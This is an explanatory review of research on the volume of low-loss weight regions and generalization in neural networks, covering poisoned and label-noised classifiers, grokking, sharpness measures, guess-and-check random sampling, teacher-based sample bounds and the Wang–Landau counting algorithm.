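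More data can enlarge the region, because the cutoff usually applies to the average loss over examples. Fan and colleagues trained networks on sets of digits in which some classes were more common than others. The volume was larger on the full unbalanced set than on a smaller balanced subset. Adding examples that the network handles easily can lower the average loss, so that more weight settings fall below the cutoff.

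In most of the other experiments, adding data shrank the regions but did not change their order by volume. The exceptions were networks that had not been trained on the added examples. Their loss could rise above the cutoff even at the anchor, leaving them with no low-loss region. A KL region always contains its anchor, so it never disappears in this way, but the anchor may perform badly on the new data.

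Scherlis and Belrose also suggest deliberately measuring the volume on narrow data. For example, the local volume around a language model, measured on a set of mathematics problems, might indicate how difficult those problems are for the model. This volume would describe the model's behavior only on those problems, and two models could rank differently on another set.

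## Whether networks in larger regions generalize better

Networks in larger regions generalize better in some comparisons and worse in others. Ordinary networks have larger local volumes than networks trained to fail on new examples. But networks trained on large datasets usually have smaller volumes than networks trained on small datasets, even though they generalize much better. All these estimates use random directions and give only lower bounds on volume, so even the clearest rankings are somewhat uncertain.

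### Poisoned networks

Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned networks on the loss

(1 − β) · (average of −log p over the training set) + β · (average of −log(1 − p) over a poison set).

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer, so the second term rewards wrong answers. The poison factor β is the share of poison examples in each training batch, and varying β produces networks with different test accuracies.

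On photographs of house numbers, the region around the network with 97.1% test accuracy was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than the region around the network with 28.2%. If the networks had 269,722 weights, like the one the same team trained on CIFAR-10, the larger region would need to be only about 9% wider in a typical direction for a gap that large. Across all the poison factors, volume and test accuracy fell together.

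Huang and colleagues explain this by the distance between the training examples and the network's boundaries between classes. Changing the weights slightly shifts these boundaries, but the training examples are still classified correctly if the boundaries are far from them. In a poisoned network trained on the swiss roll, many training points sat on small islands surrounded by the other class or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, so a small change in the weights was enough to misclassify them.

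Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison with ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10, using regions defined by KL divergence. The poisoned network again had the smaller volume at the end of training, with or without the preconditioner, but it had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the ordinary network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation images and the poison images began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that poisoning at first only slows the network's learning, so its loss is worse on all the datasets, and that networks that have learned less tend to have larger local volumes. Later, they suggest, the poisoned network overfits and its region shrinks faster than the ordinary network's.

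Fan and colleagues used a simpler kind of poisoning, adding examples with wrong labels and then training as usual. They started with 6,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding wrongly labeled examples equal to about 3% of the original data, or roughly 180 digits, made the volume noticeably smaller. A few of the lightly poisoned CIFAR-10 networks were exceptions, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the low accuracy of all their CIFAR-10 networks and to numerical error.

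### Wrong labels or extra constraints

These results can be explained without generalization. A poisoned network has to fit the poison examples as well as the ordinary training data. The measurement leaves out the poison examples, so they don't restrict the region directly, but they do restrict where training can end. Fitting them may require larger weights or more winding class boundaries, either of which could shrink the region. Fitting extra examples with correct labels could shrink it too.

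Fan and colleagues' main experiment lets us check this. They trained the same network design on correctly labelled datasets of different sizes, then measured each network's region using the loss on a small dataset. They used 500 random directions per network, a cutoff of 0.1 and several random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the choice of data.

A network trained on 60 digits classified 67.5% of the test digits correctly, and one trained on all 60,000 classified 97.7% correctly. Both fitted the 60 digits. When volume was measured using the loss on those 60 digits, the network trained on only 60 had the larger volume, even though it generalized worse. The result was the same for CIFAR-10, where test accuracy was 19.7% after training on 50 photographs and 52.8% after training on 50,000.

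Extra constraints can therefore shrink a region even when they make the network much better. The poisoning results alone don't show that bad generalization made those regions small.

Fan and colleagues report that wrong labels shrink the volume considerably more than the same number of correct labels. This shows that the content of the labels matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of generalization. Suppose a network trained on 6,000 digits already gets 95% of new digits right. Of 180 additional correct labels, only about nine would contradict its existing answers, whereas nearly all of 180 wrong labels would. Fitting the wrong labels therefore requires the network to change far more of its answers. A fairer test would compare the wrong labels with correct labels for digits that the network initially gets wrong.

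### How volume falls with the amount of data

In a second comparison, Fan and colleagues measured each network on the data it was trained on, so that the loss changed along with the network. For images, the largest radius r_max followed a power law over three orders of magnitude in dataset size:

r_max ∝ D^α,

where D is the number of training examples and α is negative. With α = −0.18, a thousand times as much data reduces the largest radius to 28% of its original length. With α = −0.34, the reduction is to about 10%.

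| Network and training method | Data | α | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, AdamW | Digits | −0.18 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| Fully connected, SGD | Digits | −0.14 | 68.1% | 97.9% |
| Convolutional, AdamW | Digits | −0.09 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| Fully connected, AdamW | CIFAR-10 | −0.34 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| Convolutional, AdamW | CIFAR-10 | −0.23 | 23.0% | 75.5% |
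| Fully connected, AdamW | Clothing | −0.37 | 63.9% | 88.2% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which suits photographs better than a fully connected design does. On both the digits and CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was more accurate, and the volume of its low-loss region fell more slowly as training examples were added. Fan and colleagues suggest that a better-suited network's loss on the small dataset already resembles its loss on all possible data, so adding examples would change its region less.

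Networks in larger regions could plausibly generalize better, but the exponent α is too sensitive to other choices to predict accuracy by itself. Training the fully connected digit network for 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data, changed α from −0.18 to −0.21 but left test accuracy almost unchanged. Switching between AdamW and SGD changed α by about as much.

People also couldn't use the power law to find a better network without more data. It relates each network to its own training set, and doesn't give the size that a well-generalizing region would have on a smaller training set.

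The swiss roll and modular arithmetic, with sums that wrap around at 97, only partly follow these patterns. With small datasets, both tasks gave the same result as the images. With sufficiently large ones, the network trained on the dataset used for the measurement sometimes had a smaller region than networks trained on more data. In those cases, the better-generalizing networks had the larger regions, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. Neither task showed any sign of a power law.

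These exceptions are less certain than the results for images, because the differences in volume were about as large as the differences between random seeds. They also don't settle whether the volume hypothesis holds for total volume, the quantity Pakman and colleagues measure.

### Grokking

Modular arithmetic is also the usual setting for grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to generalize only after much more training. Fan and colleagues found that the volume of the low-loss region fell when test accuracy jumped, whereas one might expect it to rise if good generalization required a large region.

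A network with one hidden layer was trained on about a third of all possible sums. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but the test accuracy rose dramatically and the local volume shrank. The volume had been falling steadily even while the accuracy was flat, so no sudden change in volume marked the start of generalization. It fell just as steadily when the network was trained on 30% or 31% of the sums. By contrast, additional training on handwritten digits changed both volume and accuracy very little.

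The fall in volume is hard to reconcile with using local volume as a measure of complexity. Fan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that grokked networks used simple solutions based on the cyclic structure of the problem, and that their complexity fell during training. However, description length depends on the code, and a code that exploits the regular structure of the weights can describe such a network more briefly than its local volume suggests. Local volume also leaves out all the other networks that solve the task.

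In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern with a different measure, relative flatness. It combines the curvature of the loss in the last layer with the sizes of the weights there, in a way that rescaling neurons doesn't change. Despite the name, low values mean the network is flat. In a two-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, relative flatness stayed high while the network memorized the training data and dropped sharply when the network began to generalize.

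The two findings can both be correct, because relative flatness depends on one layer while local volume depends on every weight. The rest of the network may become more sensitive to changes in its weights as the last layer becomes less sensitive. Han and colleagues also used a weight decay of 1.0, a hundred times the default in the software that Fan and colleagues used. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, and smaller weights lower the relative flatness value even if the curvature stays the same.

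Han and colleagues tested more than timing by adding a term to the loss that discouraged flat solutions. With this term, image classifiers and language models that do not normally grok generalized later. This is better evidence that flatness plays a causal role than a correlation would be, although the term may also disrupt learning in other ways. Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization, but do not consider it sufficient. The theory behind the measure assumes that the training examples are representative of all the data. Sixty digits are not very representative, which may be why large regions predicted generalization so poorly in the smallest datasets.

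### Networks trained on the same data

When the dataset stays the same, networks in larger regions tend to generalize better. Fan and colleagues varied the number of digits in each training batch and repeated the experiment with ten seeds. Smaller batches led to larger volumes and higher test accuracy. This agrees with earlier work by Keskar and colleagues, who found that large batches lead to sharper minima.

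Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which aims to find a solution whose neighbors also have low loss, gave a similar result. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most steeply, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Compared with AdamW alone, SAM found networks that had larger volumes and generalized slightly better. Test accuracy rose from 97.7% to 97.8% when training on all the digits, and from 67.5% to 67.8% when training on only 60. The gains were largest on the swiss roll with little data.

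These improvements are far smaller than the 30 percentage points gained by training on 60,000 digits rather than 60. Among networks trained on the same data, those in larger regions generalize slightly better, but adding data improves generalization much more even though it shrinks the region.

Even with fixed data, the relation between volume and generalization depends on what else changes, such as the optimizer. Networks trained with SGD generally had smaller volumes than those trained with AdamW, yet they were slightly more accurate (97.9% against 97.7% on all the digits). The two optimizers may also give the layers weights of different sizes, which can distort the volumes.

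Comparing networks trained from different random seeds is a cleaner test, because the training method stays the same. Fan and colleagues trained networks from 50 initializations on each of four datasets: 1,000 digits, 11,000 digits, 50 swiss-roll points and 800 swiss-roll points. They estimated each network's volume from only 50 directions. The relation between volume and test accuracy was noisy and differed between datasets, and it was stronger where the accuracies varied more. With 50 networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.28 to be significant at the 5% level, so a weak relation would be easy to miss.

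Fan and colleagues found the clearest relation between volume and accuracy in networks trained on 11,000 digits. When they measured the volumes of these networks on smaller subsets of those digits, the more accurate networks consistently had larger regions. They suggest that volume is most informative when the dataset is large enough to represent the task but small enough that networks still differ in accuracy.

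### Class boundaries and confidence

Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is easier to measure than volume, and researchers have tested its relation to generalization in more settings. It isn't a direct substitute, because volume depends on the product of the widths in all directions, while most measures of sharpness depend on a sum of curvatures or on a single layer. But experiments on sharpness can show whether narrow class boundaries, to which Huang and colleagues attribute small regions, necessarily mean bad generalization.

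Huang and colleagues constructed a case where networks in larger regions do not generalize better. They arranged red and blue points in rings and reduced the gap between the inner rings. A circular boundary would still have been a good solution, but it would have passed very close to many training points. SGD stopped finding it and instead produced irregular boundaries that were not close to most of the points.

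Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, varied the gap between two rings more gradually. They trained 100 networks at each setting, and every one classified all the training and test points correctly. As the rings moved closer together, the networks became sharper by two measures, relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, even though they generalized equally well.

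They also trained networks on rings with some labels assigned at random. These networks generalized badly and were even sharper, with relative flatness measurements differing by orders of magnitude. This fits the idea that sharpness depends on how tightly the class boundaries must fit around the training points. Memorizing wrong labels requires very tight boundaries, but some tasks with correct labels require them too.

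On CIFAR-10, Mason-Williams and colleagues found networks that generalized better despite being much sharper. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier with several methods, using ten initializations for each. Ordinary training gave 72.0% test accuracy and a relative flatness value of 35, where higher values mean a sharper network. Randomly rotating and cropping the training images raised the accuracy to 88.6% and the value to about 2,900. SAM, which is meant to find flat solutions, raised the accuracy to 79.4% and the value to 75.

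A weakness of these comparisons is that the networks did not fit the training images equally well. With the standard classification loss, the curvature with respect to the score for a class is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. An ordinary ResNet-18 in these experiments had a training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.99% for the correct class and a curvature of 0.0001. At a probability of 97%, the curvature is about 290 times larger. A network can therefore look flat mainly because it is extremely confident about the training images. Networks trained on rotated and cropped images reached a training accuracy of about 99% rather than 100%, so they were probably less confident.

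Relative flatness can be misleading. A network trained on entirely random CIFAR-10 labels had a value of 47, which makes it look about sixty times flatter than the network with 88.6% accuracy. The Fisher–Rao norm ranked the two correctly, with values of 283 for the random-label network and 4 for the accurate one. Two measures designed to withstand rescaling can therefore disagree about which network is sharper, even when one has learned nothing useful.

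### Flat networks that fail

Sharp networks can generalize well, but it might still be true that the very flattest ones always do. Wen, Li and Ma, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, prove that this depends on small details of the network. In their task, each input is a list of d numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer of rectified units, and the measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian. If a network fits N training examples exactly under squared error, the trace is

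(2/N) · Σ |∇f(x_i)|²,

where ∇f(x_i) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights at training input x_i. The formula contains only the training inputs, so the network's behavior elsewhere makes no difference to the trace.

Wen and colleagues use this to construct a network that memorizes its training data. Each training example has a hidden unit that responds only to that example. The network outputs zero for every input outside the training set, yet no network that fits the data has a lower trace. Another network, with four active hidden units, solves the task perfectly and has exactly the same trace.

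The memorizing units need biases, which are constants added to their inputs. Without biases, every flattest network generalizes if the number of examples is somewhat larger than d.

In experiments with 100 examples and inputs of 30 numbers, SAM found a flatter network than gradient descent with weight decay did. If the network had biases, SAM's solution generalized much worse. With a simplified form of layer normalization, which rescales the hidden units' outputs, SAM found a network that generalized almost perfectly, even though a network that memorizes the examples can be just as flat. Low sharpness alone therefore can't explain why SAM found the network that generalized.

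The two flattest networks have the same trace but need not have the same local volume. A theoretical result in *Flat Minima and Generalization* by Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) bears more directly on volume. They study convex problems and count a solution as flat only if the training loss is zero throughout a ball around it. They construct a problem where one such solution performs badly on new data while a sharp solution performs optimally. They also show that SAM can generalize badly in convex problems where ordinary gradient descent does well.

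When the loss is convex, the flat solution and the sharp one have exactly the same local volume, because the parameter settings with loss below the cutoff form a single convex region and straight lines from either solution reach all of it. A neural network's loss is generally not convex, so its solutions need not have equal local volumes.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, defend a narrower link. They consider networks with one hidden layer and no biases, Gaussian inputs, and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input. Rescaling can make any network flatter, but they argue that it cannot make every bad network as flat as the flattest ones. With rectified units and N examples, networks whose hidden units point in the wrong directions have a trace at least about √N times the minimum, even after the most favorable rescaling. They conclude that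 all the flattest networks generalize if the labels contain little noise and the network can approximate the true function closely.

They attribute the counterexample of Wen and colleagues to its discrete inputs. The memorizing network requires every training input to be a corner of the smallest convex set containing them all. They say Gaussian inputs are unlikely to meet this condition when there are as many examples as dimensions, but in that case they always do. Two random points in a plane are the ends of a line segment, and three in ordinary space are the corners of a triangle. The same holds in higher dimensions, so the memorizing network with biases exists for Gaussian inputs too.

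With so few examples, a rectified unit can single out one of them even without a bias, because its weights can make its input positive for that example and negative for all the others. The theorem for rectified units therefore appears to require more examples than dimensions, like the one by Wen and colleagues.

### Which networks volume can rank

Local volume is a reasonable guide to which of two networks generalizes better when both fit the same data about equally well and differ mainly in whether one has been poisoned. It may also detect the much smaller differences due to batch size or SAM. It is unreliable for choosing between random seeds, and it often ranks networks in the wrong order when they have trained on different amounts of data or for different lengths of time.

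A small volume is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the network was trained. It could mean that the network has memorized wrong labels, but also that it has learned from a larger dataset or has just finished grokking.

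## Drawing random weights until a network fits

Guess-and-check draws every weight at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and repeats. It therefore samples from all the networks that fit the training data, not just those around one trained network. The average test accuracy of the kept networks shows how well a typical fitting network generalizes without any optimizer. If trained networks were no more accurate, volume alone could explain why they generalize. In experiments on images, most with 32 or fewer training examples, gradient descent with a suitable scale of initial weights finds clearly more accurate networks than guess-and-check does.

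### The acceptance rate as a probability

If N out of M random networks fit the training data, N/M estimates the probability of drawing a fitting network. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) points out that this probability is proportional to the total volume of the fitting solutions when the weights are drawn from a uniform distribution. The method doesn't need a radius or a star domain, and it doesn't depend on rare directions that the sample will miss. Peleg and Hein collect 100 fitting networks for each training set, which gives an estimate that is typically off by about 10%.

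This method can require too many draws. A function that assigns each example one of two labels at random fits n examples with probability 1/2^n, so fitting 32 examples takes about 4.3 billion draws on average. A computer testing a million functions per second would need about 72 minutes for 32 examples and about 585,000 years for 64. With ten classes, fitting ten examples takes ten billion draws on average.

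Random networks differ from random functions, and their acceptance rate is closely tied to their accuracy. Write p_n for the probability of fitting n given examples. Then

p_(n+1) = p_n · a_n,

where a_n is the share of the networks fitting the first n examples that also get the next one right. Averaged over possible next examples, a_n is the test accuracy of guess-and-check. For a random function it is always 50%, so each example doubles the work. At an accuracy of 83%, the next example adds only about 20%. Random networks can also do worse than random functions at first, because many of them give the same answer to every image and so can never fit a training set with two classes.

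If the networks that fit the training data also generalize well, the number of draws needed grows more slowly as training examples are added, but it still grows. Even if networks that fit the digits so far always had a 99% chance of classifying the next one correctly, fitting all 60,000 training digits would take about 10^262 draws.

### Similar accuracy at similar loss

Chiang and colleagues used guess-and-check to argue that networks can generalize without the implicit bias of gradient descent. They trained networks with several methods that use no gradients, and found test accuracy comparable to that of SGD when there were few training examples. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on this work, Chiang, Ni and colleagues report drawing each weight of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1. The task was to tell apart two classes of digits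 or photographs, given 2 to 32 training examples. With more than 10,000 weights, the network could fit the training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but the random networks that fitted the digits generalized much better than linear models did.

Randomly drawn networks and SGD-trained networks have similar accuracy when their losses are similar. Chiang and colleagues divided each layer's weights by their norm before comparing losses, because scaling up the weights of a network that already classifies everything correctly can make its loss arbitrarily small. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss and compared accuracy within each bin. According to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most of the random networks have higher losses.

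This concession weakens the argument, because the volume hypothesis concerns all the networks that fit, and most of those have high normalized losses. If networks with lower normalized losses generalize better, and SGD finds them far more often than random sampling does, then the optimizer improves generalization in a way that volume doesn't explain.

For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used pattern search, which changes one weight at a time, and a greedy search that tries random changes to the best solution so far. Accuracy was again similar to that of SGD. They acknowledge that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis, since both methods improve a network step by step and there is no reason to expect them to reach solutions in proportion to their volume.

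### Why the initial scale matters only to gradient descent

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of digits, eight 0s and eight 7s. They collected 2,000 networks that fit these images with each method and tested them on 2,008 other images. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD reached an average accuracy of 83.6% and guess-and-check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales each layer's weights according to its number of inputs, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess-and-check barely changed.

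Random networks are insensitive to scale because of their rectified units. If f is the network's output and W_l the weights of layer l, then for any positive γ

f(W_1, …, γW_l, …, W_L) = γ · f(W_1, …, W_l, …, W_L).

Drawing weights between −0.2 and 0.2 instead of −1 and 1 makes them five times smaller. In a network with five layers, such as LeNet, this makes the outputs 5^5 = 3,125 times smaller, but the same one of the two outputs is still larger, so the network gives every image the same label as before. This scaling is exact only without biases, which make up only about half a percent of LeNet's parameters.

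The size of the network's outputs determines how long SGD keeps changing the weights. The loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct output minus the wrong one. Its slope with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.000045 at m = 10, so the example hardly affects the weights any more. If the outputs were 3,125 times smaller, m would be 0.0032 and the slope about 0.5. With large initial weights, SGD therefore practically stops as soon as it has classified the training images correctly, whereas with smaller ones it continues and moves the class boundary farther from those images.

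Chiang and colleagues had thus compared random networks with networks whose training had stalled. Peleg and Hein trained networks with SGD from Kaiming initialization and stopped after one pass through the data, when the normalized losses were similar to those of the random networks. Even at the same loss, the networks trained with SGD were more accurate.

They also took 500 random networks that already fitted the 16 digits and trained them further with SGD, which raised average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. In this task, then, SGD must have moved the networks to solutions that generalize better and are not typical of the fitting volume.

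Volume still accounts for much of the generalization here. Guessing between two classes at random gives 50% accuracy. Guess-and-check scores about 33 percentage points above that, compared with 46 for well-initialized SGD. The remaining gap may be largely due to tiny datasets, since Pakman and colleagues find that it generally shrinks as the training set grows.

### Width and depth

Chiang and colleagues also reported that wider networks generalize better under guess-and-check, which would help explain why large models work so well. Peleg and Hein attribute this result to how Chiang and colleagues normalized the loss. Dividing by the norm of a layer's weights penalizes wide layers. For example, a layer that passes k numbers on unchanged has a norm of √k, although it doesn't amplify anything. Peleg and Hein instead divide by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input image,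 which they measure on the training and test images. With that normalization, accuracy at a given loss falls as networks get wider, rather than rising.

They therefore base their main conclusions on plain average accuracy, which needs no normalization. When they widened LeNet from 269 to 43,746 parameters on the digits, SGD's accuracy improved, while guess-and-check's stayed about the same. On photographs, guess-and-check improved slightly up to 6,653 parameters and then levelled off. A fully connected network and a small ResNet gave similar results.

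The acceptance rate also hardly changed with width. This is almost the same finding as the one for average accuracy, because if two networks have the same acceptance rate at every dataset size, the relation between p_n and a_n gives them the same average accuracy. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore comes from SGD. Even the narrowest network has good solutions, since it generalized well after SGD trained it on 400 examples, but SGD doesn't find them with few examples.

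Depth had the opposite effect. Peleg and Hein started with a five-layer LeNet with 4,753 parameters and repeatedly removed the largest layer until two layers and 198 parameters remained. Guess-and-check was less accurate in deeper networks, and its acceptance rate was lower. As depth increased, SGD's accuracy stayed about the same on easy tasks, such as telling 0 from 7, but fell on harder ones, such as telling 3 from 5. Since accuracy fell with both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture. They don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks do well with plenty of data, and they suspect that randomly drawn ones would too.

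### A case where guess-and-check provably fails

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study width and depth in a problem simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The matrix has low rank, which means that its rows are combinations of only a few patterns. The network builds its answer by multiplying weight matrices,

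W = W_d · σ(W_(d−1) · … σ(W_1)…),

where d is the depth, the inner matrices have width k, and σ is an activation function applied to each entry. Guess-and-check draws the weight matrices until W matches the measurements to within a fixed error. The test is whether W is also right about the combinations of entries that nobody measured.

Suppose a two-by-two matrix has 1, 2 as its first row and 3 as the first entry of its second row. If the matrix has rank one, its rows are proportional, so the missing entry must be 6. Random networks that mostly produce matrices close to rank one will tend to fill in a value near 6. If the networks instead produce matrices with independent entries, the three known entries give no information about the fourth.

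Each entry of W is a sum over many hidden units, and as the width k grows, the entries approach independent Gaussian numbers. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check then does no better than a single random draw that ignores the measurements. For Gaussian weights, the gap between their probabilities of success shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The proof requires an activation function with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or no activation at all. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent succeeds in the two-layer version without activation, provided that the initial weights are small and the measurements preserve the sizes of low-rank matrices. Guess-and-check is therefore provably worse than gradient descent in this case.

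Increasing the depth brings the product of the random weight matrices closer to rank one, because the product stretches one direction far more than all the others. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of guess-and-check failing falls at least as fast as 1/d. This theorem has stronger assumptions: no activation function, Gaussian weights rescaled so that W has norm one, suitable measurements, and a true matrix with norm one and rank one. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, because products of many random matrices tend to be close to rank one, like the matrix that the network is supposed to find.

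In experiments with 15 measurements of a five-by-five matrix, guess-and-check got worse with width and better with depth, as the theorems predict. The same happened with leaky ReLU, an activation function that the theorems don't cover. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that finding a fit took too many draws. The theorems contain unknown constants, so we can't use them to calculate how wide or deep a network must be. The width theorem also keeps the permitted training error fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't establish whether a stricter limit would help at any given width.

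These results differ from those of Peleg and Hein, who found that width made no difference and that depth did harm. Overlap between inputs probably explains why the effect of width differs. In the matrix problem, each column of W is the network's output for a separate input, and these inputs have nothing in common. Two pictures of a 7 share many pixels, so even a very wide random network tends to give them similar outputs, and a network that fits one is more likely to fit the other. The effect of depth may differ because the functions that deep random networks tend to produce need not suit digits as well as rank-one products suit a rank-one matrix.

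### From acceptance probability to a sample requirement

In far more realistic designs, randomly drawn networks can provably generalize if they fit enough training data. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, assume that a small network, the teacher, produced all the labels without errors. Let p be the probability that a random draw computes the same function as the teacher. The number of examples guess-and-check needs to generalize grows only with log(1/p).

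1. Imagine drawing the whole list of random networks before looking at the training data. A network equivalent to the teacher appears after about 1/p draws.
2. That network fits every possible training set, so guess-and-check stops there at the latest. It therefore chooses among roughly 1/p candidates.
3. A candidate that is wrong on at least a share ε of new inputs gets N independent training examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN).
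4. The chance that any such bad candidate fits is thus at most about (1/p) · e^(−εN).

Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for N gives (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε. The exact number of candidates varies from one list to another, and allowing for this makes the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues slightly larger:

N > (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε.

With more examples than this, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is 1 in 10^300 and ε and δ are both 5%, about 14,000 examples are enough for guess-and-check to generalize, although running it could take up to about 10^300 draws. The formula is therefore useful for reasoning about typical fitting networks, even when finding one by chance is impractical.

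To get a lower bound on p, Buzaglo and colleagues count the weights that a larger network must set correctly to copy the teacher. They let each weight take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. For example, a network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a single output can reproduce a teacher with only 10 hidden units by copying those units and giving its other 990 units outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of those 990 units can take any of the Q values. Copying the teacher this way fixes 2,011 of the network's 102,001 parameters, including biases.

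With Q = 16, p is at least 16^(−2,011), or about 1 in 10^2,421. For an error of 10% and δ = 5%, the bound is about 56,000 examples. It would be 2.8 million if the copy had to match in every parameter.

In networks with several hidden layers, the requirement includes the teacher's width in each layer times the larger network's width in the previous layer. The requirement falls considerably if every unit has its own scale factor, as with some common normalization methods. Setting that factor to zero switches off the whole unit, so extra width adds to the requirement only in proportion to the number of units.

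Buzaglo and colleagues also bound the share of fitting networks that generalize badly. For most training sets, the share with an error of at least ε is below

δ = 2 · exp(−(εN − ln(1/p)) / 6).

In the same case with 60,000 training examples, fewer than one in 10^30 of the networks that fit them would have an error of 10% or more. This is a precise form of the volume hypothesis, and it follows from the existence of a small enough teacher.

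No one knows whether real tasks have such teachers. For ResNet-18, which has a 30% error on ImageNet photographs, the bound would require a teacher with an eighth as many channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. Buzaglo and colleagues consider this size plausible but can't check whether such a network exists, because standard training might fail to find it. If the teacher itself makes some errors, the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Their bound for continuous weights covers only two-layer networks and requires the training examples to keep a minimum angle from the teacher's boundaries. On Gaussian data, this angle was so small that the bound was no better than the one for weights with Q values.

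The theory is consistent with the poor results of guess-and-check on small datasets. Even if half of all random networks were equivalent to the teacher, the formula would require 59 examples to guarantee an error below 20% with δ = 5%, while most of the experiments use 32 or fewer. The theory is also consistent with the failure of very wide matrix products, because the required number of examples grows with width while the number of measurements in those experiments stays fixed. It applies to gradient descent only if training samples solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, and Scherlis and Belrose cite some evidence that it does.

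A newer theorem, from *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025), shows that the error can fall to zero for networks that output real numbers and match every training example exactly. If the parameter space has dimension D and the settings equivalent to the teacher form a set of dimension D_T, then D − D_T + 1 examples are enough for almost every fitting network to be equivalent to the teacher. In the two-weight network that multiplies its input by w₁w₂, the settings with the correct product form a curve, so D is 2, D_T is 1, and two examples are enough.

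The theorem requires noiseless labels and smooth activation functions such as tanh, so it doesn't cover ReLU. Exact fits to real-valued labels generally have zero volume, so guess-and-check would never find one. Yoshida and colleagues prove that networks within a small distance of an exact fit are also very likely to have small error.

### Guessing near a pretrained model

Random guessing becomes practical when it starts from a pretrained network. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of pretrained language models and measured how often this improved their scores on tasks such as arithmetic puzzles. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the share of guesses that improved scores rose steadily with model size. Most of these guesses helped with some tasks and hurt others.

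Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that keeps the best guesses and combines their answers by vote. With 50 guesses kept, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same amount of training computation, although some of the gain came from better answer formatting. In a small model that predicts curves, 1,000 guesses around untrained weights produced no useful solution, while guesses around weights pretrained on several kinds of curve did. The high density of good solutions therefore comes from pretraining and is not evidence that such solutions are common under the initialization distribution.

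## Counting networks by training and test score

Guess-and-check becomes impractical beyond a few dozen training examples, because networks that fit more data are too rare to find by random sampling. The Wang–Landau algorithm can still count them, using a random walk that avoids the kinds of network it has already visited often. It produces a density of states, which is the amount of parameter space with a given training and test score. This shows how well a typical network that fits the data generalizes. In some experiments, typical networks generalize at least as well as networks trained by gradient descent. In others, the trained networks generalize better, but the gap mostly shrinks as the training set grows.

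### How the walk learns to count

The algorithm comes from physics, where the density of states is the number of arrangements a system has at each energy. Wang and Landau applied it to grids of magnetic spins that point either up or down in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm to calculate the density of states*. A network whose weights are all +1 or −1 has the same structure, with the training score in place of the energy. With N weights, there are 2^N possible networks.

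A network might multiply three inputs by three such weights and answer "yes" if the sum is positive. The correct answer to both training examples, (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), is "yes". Of the eight possible networks, two get neither example right, four get one right and two get both right. The algorithm can find these proportions without listing the networks.

1. Set the estimate g to 1 for each of the three scores, and start from a random network.
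2. Propose a change, such as flipping the sign of one random weight, and compute the new score.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)). Otherwise keep the current network.
4. Multiply g for the current score by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and record one visit to that score.
5. Once every score has at least 80% of the average number of visits, replace f with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue from step 2.
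6. Stop when f is extremely close to 1. Wang and Landau suggest about 1.00000001, which takes 27 square roots.

Suppose g has reached the true values of 2, 4 and 2. If a network gets both examples right, two of its three possible flips lower the score to 1. The walk accepts them with probability 2/4, so it moves down with probability 1/3. If a network gets one example right, one of its three flips raises the score to 2. The walk always accepts that flip, so it also moves up with probability 1/3 and visits the two scores equally often. If g(1) were too low, the walk would visit a score of 1 too often, and each visit would raise g(1). The large early values of f give a rough estimate, and the smaller ones refine it.

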